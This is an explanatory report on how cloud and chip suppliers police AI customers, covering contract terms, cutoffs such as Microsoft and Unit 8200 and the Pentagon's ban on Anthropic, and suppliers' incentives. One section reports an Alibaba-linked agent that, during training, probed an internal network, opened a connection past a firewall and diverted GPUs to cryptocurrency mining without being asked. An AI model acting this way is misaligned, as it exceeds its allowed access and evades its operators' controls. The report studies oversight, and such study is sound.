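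Nvidia can make its direct customers responsible for how others use its products. An undated version of Nvidia's *AI Product Agreement* requires customers to notify Nvidia in writing if they know or suspect that someone is using its AI products in breach of the terms, and to enforce their own agreements concerning those products. Nvidia may also require companies that offer its products as a cloud service to join one of its partner programs. If a shopper misuses a retailer's chatbot, however, Nvidia can act under the contract only against its own customer, which might be a cloud provider that spends billions of dollars on its chips.

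A license for model weights reaches people beyond the first to download them, because anyone who passes on an Nvidia model must include a copy of the license. A small company that downloads the model from a stranger's website still receives Nvidia's terms. Someone who only chats with a hosted copy doesn't receive the weights, and the license doesn't normally bind them. People who modify a model can offer their changes under different terms.

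### What the terms leave out

None of the general cloud terms requires customers to test a model before deploying it. The main exception is AWS's policy for its AI services, which requires customers who use them for "consequential decisions", such as hiring, lending or medical diagnosis, to assess the risks and put in place suitable testing, human oversight and other safeguards. AWS can also ask customers about their intended uses and how they comply with the policy.

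A $40 refund probably isn't a consequential decision, so the retailer could launch its chatbot without testing it. The duty to test would apply if the chatbot decided which shoppers could buy a sofa on credit. Even then, AWS doesn't specify which tests to run, what score a model must reach or who should check the results, so the retailer could count asking the chatbot a dozen questions as a test.

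The terms also require little reporting. If the chatbot granted thousands of mistaken refunds or gave advice that poisoned somebody, neither AWS's agreement nor Google's terms for AI services would require the retailer to tell the cloud provider. The notification duty in Nvidia's AI Product Agreement covers only license violations, so it wouldn't apply to an accident in which everybody followed the rules.

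AWS and Google also don't generally require a guardrail. Most of the bans concern what a customer is trying to do, such as deceive or harass people, so they apply well to fraudsters but are less useful against an AI agent that does something its owner never intended.

AWS could fill these gaps without a new law. It can change its policies at any time by posting a revised version online, and customers accept the change by continuing to use its services. It could add a testing requirement for public chatbots, although it would then have to decide whether to enforce that requirement.

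### What is known about enforcement

AWS says it "may" investigate suspected violations, but doesn't promise to look into every complaint. Anyone can report abuse through a website or by email. In its 2022 statement to shareholders, Amazon said that AWS had turned down customers whose proposed uses would break its policy. It was discussing machine-learning services such as its facial recognition software, and gave no number or examples.

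Google notifies people in the product or by email once it confirms that they have broken the rules, according to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

The best comparative evidence is old and covers developers. Klyman reports that in 2023 all ten leading developers in a Stanford transparency study published which uses they allowed and prohibited. Only three disclosed how they enforced those rules, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. Private exceptions also make the published rules harder to interpret. For example, a weapons maker might negotiate permission to use a model whose public policy forbids weapons work, while outsiders would still believe the ban applied to everyone.

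Klyman explains that the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies to regulators and to the companies that build on their models, but does not require them to enforce those policies. China's rules for generative AI go further and require providers to act against illegal use by warning users, limiting what they can do or suspending the service.

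## When have suppliers cut customers off?

Cloud providers seldom announce that they have suspended a customer, so the known cases are mostly large or disputed and may not resemble routine suspensions for fraud. The best-documented case is from September 2025, when Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 collects electronic intelligence for the Israeli military. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) recounts press reports that in 2022 the unit began storing Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud because it lacked the infrastructure to hold so many recordings itself. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. The program was reportedly designed to let the unit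 analyze millions of calls a day.

Microsoft had already investigated the Israeli military's use of Azure once, after press reports about it and amid protests by employees. The New Arab counts a dozen protesting employees who lost their jobs or were arrested. Microsoft and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms or used its technology to harm people. The company added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

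The Guardian and the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine then investigated the phone recordings with help from intelligence sources. The Guardian published its article on August 6. Nine days later, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, and said its standard terms prohibit this kind of use.

Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that reviewers in the second review had read the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and that Microsoft had never opened the ministry's files. Microsoft's records showed that the ministry used AI services and storage in the Netherlands. On September 25, Microsoft announced that it had disabled the subscriptions involved.

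Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. A storage bill shows how many terabytes a customer uses, but not whether the files are phone calls. Many of the same business records presumably existed during the first review, when nobody had told Microsoft which part of the military or which data center to look at. The records helped Microsoft check a specific accusation, but Microsoft hadn't found the problem through them.

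Microsoft cut off only part of what it sold to Israel and continued other work, including cybersecurity. Smith didn't name the AI services or explain what the unit did with them, so it is hard to tell how much of this case concerns the misuse of AI models rather than storage.

The unit also had time to prepare, since Microsoft announced its decision 50 days after The Guardian's article. Berger cites unnamed Israeli officials who said that the unit had expected the move, backed up its data and suffered no operational damage. Officials might say this even if it were untrue, but intelligence sources also told The Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions. If the sources were right, the surveillance continued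 without Microsoft.

### Parler and Railway

In January 2021, a few days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. AWS had much easier evidence to work with in this case because the posts were public. It cited 98 posts that it said encouraged violence, all of which it had reported to Parler over the previous weeks, and concluded that Parler could not reliably remove such material. It gave Parler about a day's notice. A federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service, and Parler returned about five weeks later with another host. A chatbot company whose users produce illegal material could face the same treatment, although no AI model was involved in Parler's case.

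A customer can also lose service without misusing it. Railway runs other companies' applications on its own and rented machines, and has over three million users, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026). On May 19, 2026, an automated system at Google Cloud suspended Railway's main account. In *Incident Report*, Railway's own description of the outage, Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) say that the suspension was a mistake, that the same action affected many other Google accounts, and that Google did not warn customers beforehand.

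Railway's monitoring detected failures at 22:10 UTC, and its engineers identified the cause nine minutes later. Google restored access to the account at 22:29. The outage still lasted about eight hours because restoring access did not restart the systems that the suspension had stopped. The last disks came back at 23:54 and the network at around 01:30, and Railway then had to restore its own services in stages.

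Applications on Railway's own hardware and on AWS kept running, but users soon lost access to them because the system that supplied the routes for internet traffic ran on Google's cloud. Copies of those routes stored elsewhere began to expire at 22:35, and at the worst point every application Railway hosted was unreachable.

Google's evidence remains unknown. TechRadar mentions suspicious activity, but InfoQ (2026) reported that Google had given no public explanation. InfoQ also quotes a Railway customer who moved to Microsoft's Azure in an emergency. Railway plans to keep Google only as a backup for the systems that direct traffic.

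Railway had engineers on call and a Google account manager it could contact. The furniture retailer may have neither, so it could wait far longer than ten minutes for somebody to reverse a mistake. If its chatbot ran on Railway, the chatbot would have gone offline because of a dispute between two other companies.

### The firewall alerts at Alibaba

A warning from a cloud provider can also help a customer that has lost control of its own AI. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team linked to Alibaba, describes training an agent called ROME with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The violations included probes of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

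The firewall did not identify an AI agent as the cause, and the team first suspected faulty settings or an outside intruder. When the violations kept recurring at irregular times, the team compared the alert times with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent's logs showed that it started these actions itself, although none of its tasks called for them. In one episode, it opened a connection to an outside computer, which could have let someone in past the firewall. It also diverted some of the GPUs to mining.

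This first-hand account is fairly convincing because two separate sets of records match. But the team doesn't give the number of episodes, publish the logs in the paper, or report that Alibaba Cloud suspended anything. The team responded to the episodes by adding examples of safe behavior to the agent's training.

The supplier saw the strange traffic, and the customer had the records needed to explain it. This kind of detection could still work under confidential computing, which would not hide that a machine is contacting an unfamiliar address. Such detection would do little to catch a fraudster's chatbot, because its traffic looks ordinary.

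If Alibaba Cloud had automatically suspended the account at the first alert, as Google did with Railway, it would have stopped the mining sooner. But the team might also have lost access to the records that revealed the cause, if it kept them on the same cloud.

### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

In February 2026, the US government tried to get suppliers to stop dealing with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms.

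On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Civilian agencies such as the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management stopped using it within days, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Just over an hour after Trump's order, Hegseth announced on X that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

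Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon and Google, which work for the military, to stop renting Anthropic the machines on which it trains and runs Claude. Any chip vendor with military business would also have had to stop supplying Anthropic. Anthropic owned very little of its hardware, so it might have been unable to continue. Amazon and Google would also have damaged their own investments, since Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a court filing that Google and AWS each owned at least 10% of its stock.

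The formal letter Anthropic received on March 4 was much narrower. It excluded the company from supplying products or services, directly or as a subcontractor, for national security systems. The next day the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days, and extended the ban to work under defense companies' contracts.

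The cloud providers followed the narrower version. *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026) reports that by March 6 Microsoft, Google and Amazon had all said they would keep offering Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Microsoft decided this after its lawyers studied the rule, according to a report carried by Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* reports that Microsoft kept Claude in its office software, GitHub and its AI catalog for everyone except the Pentagon. There is no sign that a cloud provider or chip vendor stopped supplying Anthropic itself, and the company launched new models in June, which would have been very difficult without rented chips.

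Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two laws. The California court temporarily blocked one designation in March and ruled for Anthropic in August. It found that Hegseth's broader ban, which it called a "secondary boycott", went beyond what the law allowed. It also found that the government punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied the company a proper chance to respond beforehand.

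A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. The majority found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

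That part of the dispute is unresolved. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The decision was still pending on November 20, when Morse thought the court would probably agree (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, cloud providers can sell Claude to ordinary customers, including defense contractors for their civilian business, but not for Pentagon work.

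The two courts also took different views of what a supplier can do to a model already in use. The Pentagon had worried that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, change a deployed model or shut it down. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version before use. The appeals court majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse certain military tasks. Both findings can be true, because a developer that cannot shut down a deployed model still decides how its next version behaves.

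### Amazon's part in the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The US government acted against Anthropic again in June 2026, and this time a cloud provider, Amazon, helped start the process. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Amazon researchers got the model to provide information about how to carry out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from a publisher whose founder sits on Amazon's board.

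Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to sources who spoke to Fortune (2026). Jassy reportedly stressed that he was also worried about other developers' models. Amazon has not confirmed the tests. A spokesman said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

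On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they lived and including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. It probably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. A cloud provider would have had the same problem.

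Experts disputed how serious the finding was. Anthropic told officials that the technique was simple and worked on other models. The company also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the researchers had asked the sort of questions people defending a computer system would ask.

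Accounts also differ on how much warning Anthropic received. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. The Decoder reports that officials had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw it voluntarily.

The government lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic added guardrails that blocked some cybersecurity questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic restored the model on its own platforms on July 1, and customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft regained access soon after. Some users complained that the guardrails blocked basic biology questions and restricted ordinary coding.

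Amazon was Anthropic's host, shareholder and sales channel, and it also develops competing models. Those roles probably helped it get officials in Washington to listen, but they gave it mixed motives. Its researchers seem to have found the weakness by asking the model questions, which any customer could have done. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a cloud provider can detect misuse by monitoring its customers.

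### Detection, due process and effect

| Case | Who raised the problem | Evidence | What stopped | What the affected company or unit did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200, 2025 | Journalists | Storage use and Microsoft's internal records | Some storage and AI services | Reportedly backed up its data and planned to move it |
| Parler, 2021 | AWS | Public posts | The whole site | Found another host |
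| Railway, 2026 | Google's automated system, by mistake | Not disclosed | The main account, then every hosted application | Recovered and made plans to depend less on Google |
| Alibaba's agent | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Network traffic | Nothing, as far as is known | Traced the cause and changed its training |
| Anthropic's government work, 2026 | The Pentagon | A contract dispute and a four-page memo | Claude in defense work and at several civilian agencies | Sued and kept selling Claude to private customers |
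| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Amazon's researchers | Test conversations | Two models, for everyone | Added guardrails and relaunched |

Routine monitoring by a cloud provider uncovered a real AI problem in only one of these cases, Alibaba's, where the supplier and the customer were connected. Cloud providers probably find more problems than these cases show, because they have little reason to publicize an ordinary suspension. The Unit 8200 case is still discouraging, because Microsoft had a suspicious public, worried employees and an outside firm helping it, and it still needed journalists to find the right customer. Newspapers such as The Guardian are unlikely to investigate an obscure company that rents machines to run scams.

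Microsoft could have learned more by reading the ministry's files, but that would have broken a promise of privacy that hospitals, banks and governments rely on. A cloud provider that opens one customer's files after a newspaper article will also face pressure to open others. Protecting whistleblowers and giving outsiders a way to submit evidence would be less intrusive, but both depend on someone inside the customer's organization being willing to talk.

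Unit 8200 had seven weeks' warning, counting from the first public accusation, while Railway had none. Warning gives an innocent customer time to correct a mistake, but it also lets a guilty one copy its data and leave. A supplier could partly avoid this trade-off by first restricting only the service under suspicion, preserving the customer's data and having a person review the case quickly. Microsoft disabled only particular subscriptions, whereas Google's system suspended an account that millions of people indirectly depended on.

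Anthropic could argue in court that the government had violated its constitutional right to a fair procedure. Customers in the United States generally can't make that argument against a cloud provider, because it is a private company. They have only their contract and ordinary law, which may give a small customer on standard terms very little protection.

Berger sees a benefit in this freedom. Courts and internal watchdogs often defer to security agencies, so a technology company may be the only outsider both able and willing to stop an abusive surveillance program. But Berger doubts that companies are well placed to make such decisions, and asks how far they should go. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance itself, it might have to consider withdrawing Word and Excel too. Berger recommends clear public policies and suggests that lawmakers consider a role in these decisions. Involving lawmakers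 could backfire where the government favors the program.

The effect of a cutoff depends mainly on whether the customer can replace what it loses. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 completely because, unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, it controlled the weights. Storage and raw computing power are easier to replace, so Parler needed only a willing host. Large buyers can protect themselves by using several suppliers. Lockheed Martin, for example, expected little disruption from the ban on Claude in defense work because it did not depend on any single language model.

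A supplier's refusal would have more effect if its competitors applied similar rules, but there is little evidence that they do. The digital rights group EFF wrote to Google and Amazon about their human rights commitments, and neither gave a substantive answer. Amazon, which the intelligence sources named as the next host of Unit 8200's recordings, did not acknowledge the letter.

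## How strong is suppliers' bargaining position, and what do they gain from policing customers?

In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rented a whole data center in Memphis, Tennessee, from Elon Musk's SpaceX. The site, Colossus 1, holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk had built it to train Grok, a competitor to Claude. Three months earlier he had called Anthropic "evil", according to Roytburg's *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (2026). He now wrote on X that its senior staff had impressed him, but that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

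No other compute supplier seems to have publicly claimed such a broad safety power over a leading AI developer. Whether SpaceX could use it depends on what the contract allows and whether it can afford to lose the customer.

### What the contract allows

The official announcement did not include Musk's condition, and Roytburg found it unclear whether the contract does. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) presumed that Musk himself would decide what counts as harming humanity, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. Musk didn't say what evidence he would need or whether Anthropic could appeal.

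The companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describe a more ordinary right, which lets either side end the agreements for any reason on 90 days' notice after an initial period. *Anthropic and SpaceX*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), compares the terms SpaceX disclosed in June with those Anthropic disclosed in October, after the companies had enlarged the deal.

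| | Terms in June 2026 | Terms in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total if the deal runs its course | About $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End date | May 2029 | Some time in 2029 |
| First chance to give notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |

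This exit right would be a poor safety tool. SpaceX can't use it before January 2027, and a dangerous model could do a lot of damage during the 90 days that follow. AWS's standard terms let it suspend a customer immediately upon notice. SpaceX's contract may have a faster procedure for serious breaches, as most cloud contracts do, but the terms in the filings don't include one.

SpaceX can also leave for purely commercial reasons. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, Musk said in late May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for a short term because "we might need it back at some point" if computing power became very scarce. He also promised Anthropic a reasonable "off-ramp". If SpaceX gave notice and cited the good of humanity, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was worried about Claude or wanted the chips for Grok.

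Claude would keep running if the supplier took back its machines, because Anthropic also runs it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic used the new capacity to raise usage limits for its paying customers, so losing it would most likely mean lower limits.

### Who depends on whom

SpaceX disclosed that one unnamed customer of its AI division brought in 34.5% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 19.5% in the second. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that this makes Anthropic a bigger source of income for SpaceX than the US government. SpaceX's AI division made its first profit in the same quarter.

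The 34.5% comes to about $5.03 billion. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure that quarter at $9.86 billion. If Bloomberg's source is right, about half of that spending went to SpaceX. SpaceX probably supplied a smaller share of the machines, because, according to Anthropic, short-term computing power costs it significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts.

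So each company would hurt itself by ending the deal, but SpaceX could probably recover faster than Anthropic. SpaceX told the SEC in June that it could "easily" find other customers for the chips because computing power was so scarce, or use them for its own models. It had a legal motive to say so, since it was explaining why it didn't have to publish the contracts, but the claim was plausible. Google had already agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips from October, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI* (2026). Anthropic was short of capacity. Demand for its products had surprised it, and it rushed to sign deals, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

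Anthropic will be most vulnerable in the spring of 2027. By then, SpaceX could withdraw its machines, and much of the capacity Anthropic has lined up elsewhere won't be ready. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments can still be terminated or depend on conditions, such as a partner getting financing or permits. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic expects to pay only 2% of that sum before October 2027.

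After that the advantage may pass to Anthropic. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that SpaceX plans to build about 13 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027. That is more than 40 times the size of Colossus 1, and SpaceX can hardly use it all for Grok. An analyst told Roytburg in May that Musk wouldn't want billions of dollars' worth of chips "sitting idle", and he will soon have far more chips to keep in use.

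Both companies have talked as if they could do without the other. In November, Anthropic executives reportedly told analysts that the arrangement would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but that the opposite would happen, and that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts, according to a Serbian news summary, *Musk* (2026). These statements are probably part of the negotiation and weak evidence of what either company will do.

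There is no sign that SpaceX has used its position to change how Claude behaves. It has kept renting to Anthropic even though Musk has publicly criticized Claude (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, 2026). A supplier that gets a third of its revenue from one customer would need a very good reason to cut that customer off.

### The review board that Microsoft bypassed

Microsoft once had a more direct way to influence a developer's models than SpaceX, which can only take its machines back. Microsoft was OpenAI's main cloud provider and largest investor, and the two companies ran a joint Deployment Safety Board to review and approve OpenAI's most advanced models before either company released them. The board could in principle delay a launch or ask for more safety work.

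The board's best-known failure involved Microsoft. In June 2024 Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied using the model, but later acknowledged that some of the tests had used it without the board's prior review.

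OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what the safety board had approved. In March 2025, Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the directors the safety board had approved three improvements to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one. Hagey also reported that the independent directors learned of the Indian tests only when an employee approached one of the directors after a six-hour board meeting.

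Microsoft had the technical means to enforce the board's decisions, because OpenAI's models ran on its machines. But it also wanted to put the models into its own products, which gave it a strong reason to favor early launches. Both companies profited from releases, and the public couldn't see the board's decisions. A similar board would be more credible if it had outside members with a vote and had to publish a short explanation of each approval.

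It is unclear whether the board still meets. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms as part of OpenAI's restructuring. Microsoft kept about 27% of the company and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The announcement didn't mention the board, and neither company seems to have clarified its status since. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a promise that a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent could halt a release, which moved the formal power to stop a model away from the supplier.

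### Why a supplier might police its customers

Suppliers have the clearest incentive to police customers when misuse harms the suppliers directly. When a thief runs up a large bill on a stolen account, the cloud provider and the victim often dispute who should pay. An agent that mines cryptocurrency uses chips that could serve paying customers, and a customer that attacks other computers can get the provider's internet addresses blocked. Cloud providers would look for these problems even without any concern for AI safety. They have much less reason to check whether a customer's chatbot gives shoppers dangerous advice about cleaning products, because the shoppers bear the harm.

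Reputation matters mostly when the customer is well known. Microsoft investigated an Israeli intelligence unit after newspapers reported on it. Microsoft would get little credit for putting the same effort into investigating an unknown company that rents eight chips, and announcing the result would only publicize that criminals had been using Azure.

Employees can sometimes push a company further than its customers do. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze military drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. Companies have since become less tolerant of such campaigns, as Microsoft's treatment of its protesters shows. Employees can also only object to customers they know about, so this pressure, too, works best when the customer is well known.

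Suppliers can also sell safety as a product. Google sells Model Armor separately, Amazon charges for its guardrails, and Nvidia's full agent blueprint helps it sell hardware. These sales give suppliers a reason to invest in better tools, but also a reason to leave some protections out of the basic price, because a cloud provider that turned on all its filters for everyone for free would have fewer upgrades to sell.

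Finally, suppliers may act voluntarily in the hope of avoiding stricter laws or shaping the laws that do come. A large cloud provider that already checks its customers might welcome a rule that makes everyone else do the same, because it has already spent the money and a small competitor would find the rule more expensive. The prospect of lawsuits gives suppliers a similar reason to act.

### What policing costs

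In its filing, Anthropic gave a rare estimate that customers who break the rules accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Its revenue in that period was about $33.2 billion, so the estimate comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion.

Anthropic is a developer, not a cloud provider, and most of these violations may have had little to do with dangerous uses. But if cloud providers have a similar share of rule-breaking customers, strict enforcement would noticeably reduce their revenue. They also lose revenue when a developer bans a customer, because the developer then needs less computing power.

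Investigations are expensive compared with what a small customer pays. Suppose the furniture retailer spends $100 a month on a managed model service and the cloud provider keeps $20 of that as profit. An employee who costs $40 an hour would use up that profit by spending half an hour on one flagged conversation. The provider will therefore want software to make the decision. This helps explain why small customers face automatic suspensions, while large ones can negotiate exemptions and call an account manager.

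Policing can also drive away customers who have done nothing wrong. Railway, for example, plans to depend less on Google. A hospital might leave a cloud provider that reads too many messages, even if the provider has never stopped a criminal.

### When the supplier is also an investor and a rival

Suppliers have invested heavily in the developers they might have to discipline. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Azure. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic. Any of the four would lose a customer and part of its investment by cutting Anthropic off.

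Anthropic has committed to spending at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, which makes leaving very expensive. But it pays only as the providers deliver that capacity, so the contracts also discourage them from withholding it.

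Investing in an AI company doesn't necessarily bring voting power. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its planned stock market listing, the company says its business partners mainly hold a class of stock with almost no voting rights. They therefore can't use those shares to demand a safety test or replace a director. Their influence has to come from contracts, the computing power they supply, or personal contacts at the company.

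The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) looked at such contracts in a staff report of January 2025. The agency had used its legal powers to get documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It found that the cloud providers had received, to varying degrees:

- equity and a share of the developer's revenue
- rights to be consulted, some control over the developer's decisions, and some exclusivity
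- promises that the developer would spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud
- access to models, intellectual property, and confidential technical and business information.

FTC staff worried that these terms could make it harder for other companies to get computing power and skilled engineers, raise the cost of changing clouds, and give the investors information that their competitors lack. The same terms could also be useful for safety. A cloud provider that sees a model's test results before launch can prepare filters for it, and a right to be consulted could become a right to object. But those results would also be valuable to a rival developer.

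Anthropic makes a similar complaint about its suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft need chips for their own AI products and could put those products first, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. They could also learn about Anthropic's business from the capacity it orders and use that to compete. OpenAI may be even more exposed. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites press reports that Microsoft received close to half of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025.

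A supplier with this many roles will have trouble persuading people that it acted for safety. Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5 raised this doubt, and Musk has the same problem with Grok. Having an independent body check the evidence before a cutoff would protect the developer and would also protect an honest supplier from suspicion.

Even giving such a body a full picture of who supplies whom would be hard. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's filing with those of its suppliers, investors and hosts and counted 18 relationships. Each side named the other in only four.

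Suppliers also face legal risk if they agree on common rules. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to refuse to serve the same developer, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal boycott under American antitrust law. They can share information about attacks with less risk, and each can adopt strict terms independently. A regulator could impose one rule on all of them, which would keep customers from avoiding it by switching suppliers.

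### How easily can customers leave?

**Other clouds.** If the furniture retailer runs an open-weight model on rented machines, an engineer can probably move it to another provider in a few days. A retailer that uses Claude through Amazon can get the same model from Google or Microsoft, but Anthropic's own rules will still apply because Anthropic imposes them on every cloud. Switching clouds therefore frees a customer from the old provider's conditions, but not from those set by the developer of a closed model.

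Anthropic has also made its work easier to move between suppliers, at much greater expense. It spent years building software that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD across several clouds, which lowers its costs and its dependence on any one supplier. But when every large cloud is full, Anthropic can move work among the machines it already rents but can't replace any it loses.

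The retailer could also buy its own hardware. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, renting eight chips costs about $17,000 a month. If a comparable server costs $300,000, it pays for itself in about a year and a half, not counting electricity and repairs. Buying is therefore reasonable only if the chatbot is busy. It also removes the cloud provider and leaves only the chip vendor, which can't see the chatbot.

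The largest developers are also trying to depend less on cloud providers, but they are replacing old dependencies with new ones. Anthropic plans to lease chips in data centers dedicated to its own use, paying $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Forlini reports that the chipmaker Broadcom may provide $42 billion of the financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. Anthropic would gain more control over the machines, but Google and Amazon, two of the cloud providers it wants to depend on less, would help pay for them.

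A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 gigabytes of memory if each parameter takes up half a byte, so it can fit on a single gaming graphics card. Such a model is far weaker than the best ones, but it can write a convincing letter impersonating a pensioner's bank. A fraudster who runs it at home has no cloud account for a provider to close, and the shop that sold the card had no reason to ask what it was for.

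A customer could also turn to Chinese suppliers, which are outside US control. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had failed to train a model on Huawei's Ascend processors, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. It now runs part of its public service on Huawei's chips. Inference is what matters for the safety of deployed models, so Nvidia could not have kept a finished DeepSeek model offline by refusing to sell more chips.

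Switching to Huawei is harder for customers outside China. Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and Chinese companies want most of them. Engineers also have to adapt software they wrote for Nvidia's chips. A customer who switches is still subject to a supplier's preferences, as Huawei's politically cautious version of DeepSeek's R1 shows.

### When shortage helps and exit wins

A customer will usually accept a safety condition if obeying it costs less than leaving. Suppose a cloud provider requires a retailer to run a guardrail that costs $300 a month, and moving to a competitor would cost $4,000 in engineers' time. The move would pay for itself only after 13 months, and the competitor might adopt the same rule by then. The retailer will probably stay and run the guardrail.

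The same $4,000 switching cost would not stop a fraudster who earns $20,000 a month from scam messages. A working guardrail would end the business, while a fraudster who switched suppliers would earn back the cost in six days. Suppliers' conditions therefore have the most effect on careless or busy customers and the least on those who want to cause harm. Making it harder to leave helps a little, but the fraudster could also run a model on a graphics card at home.

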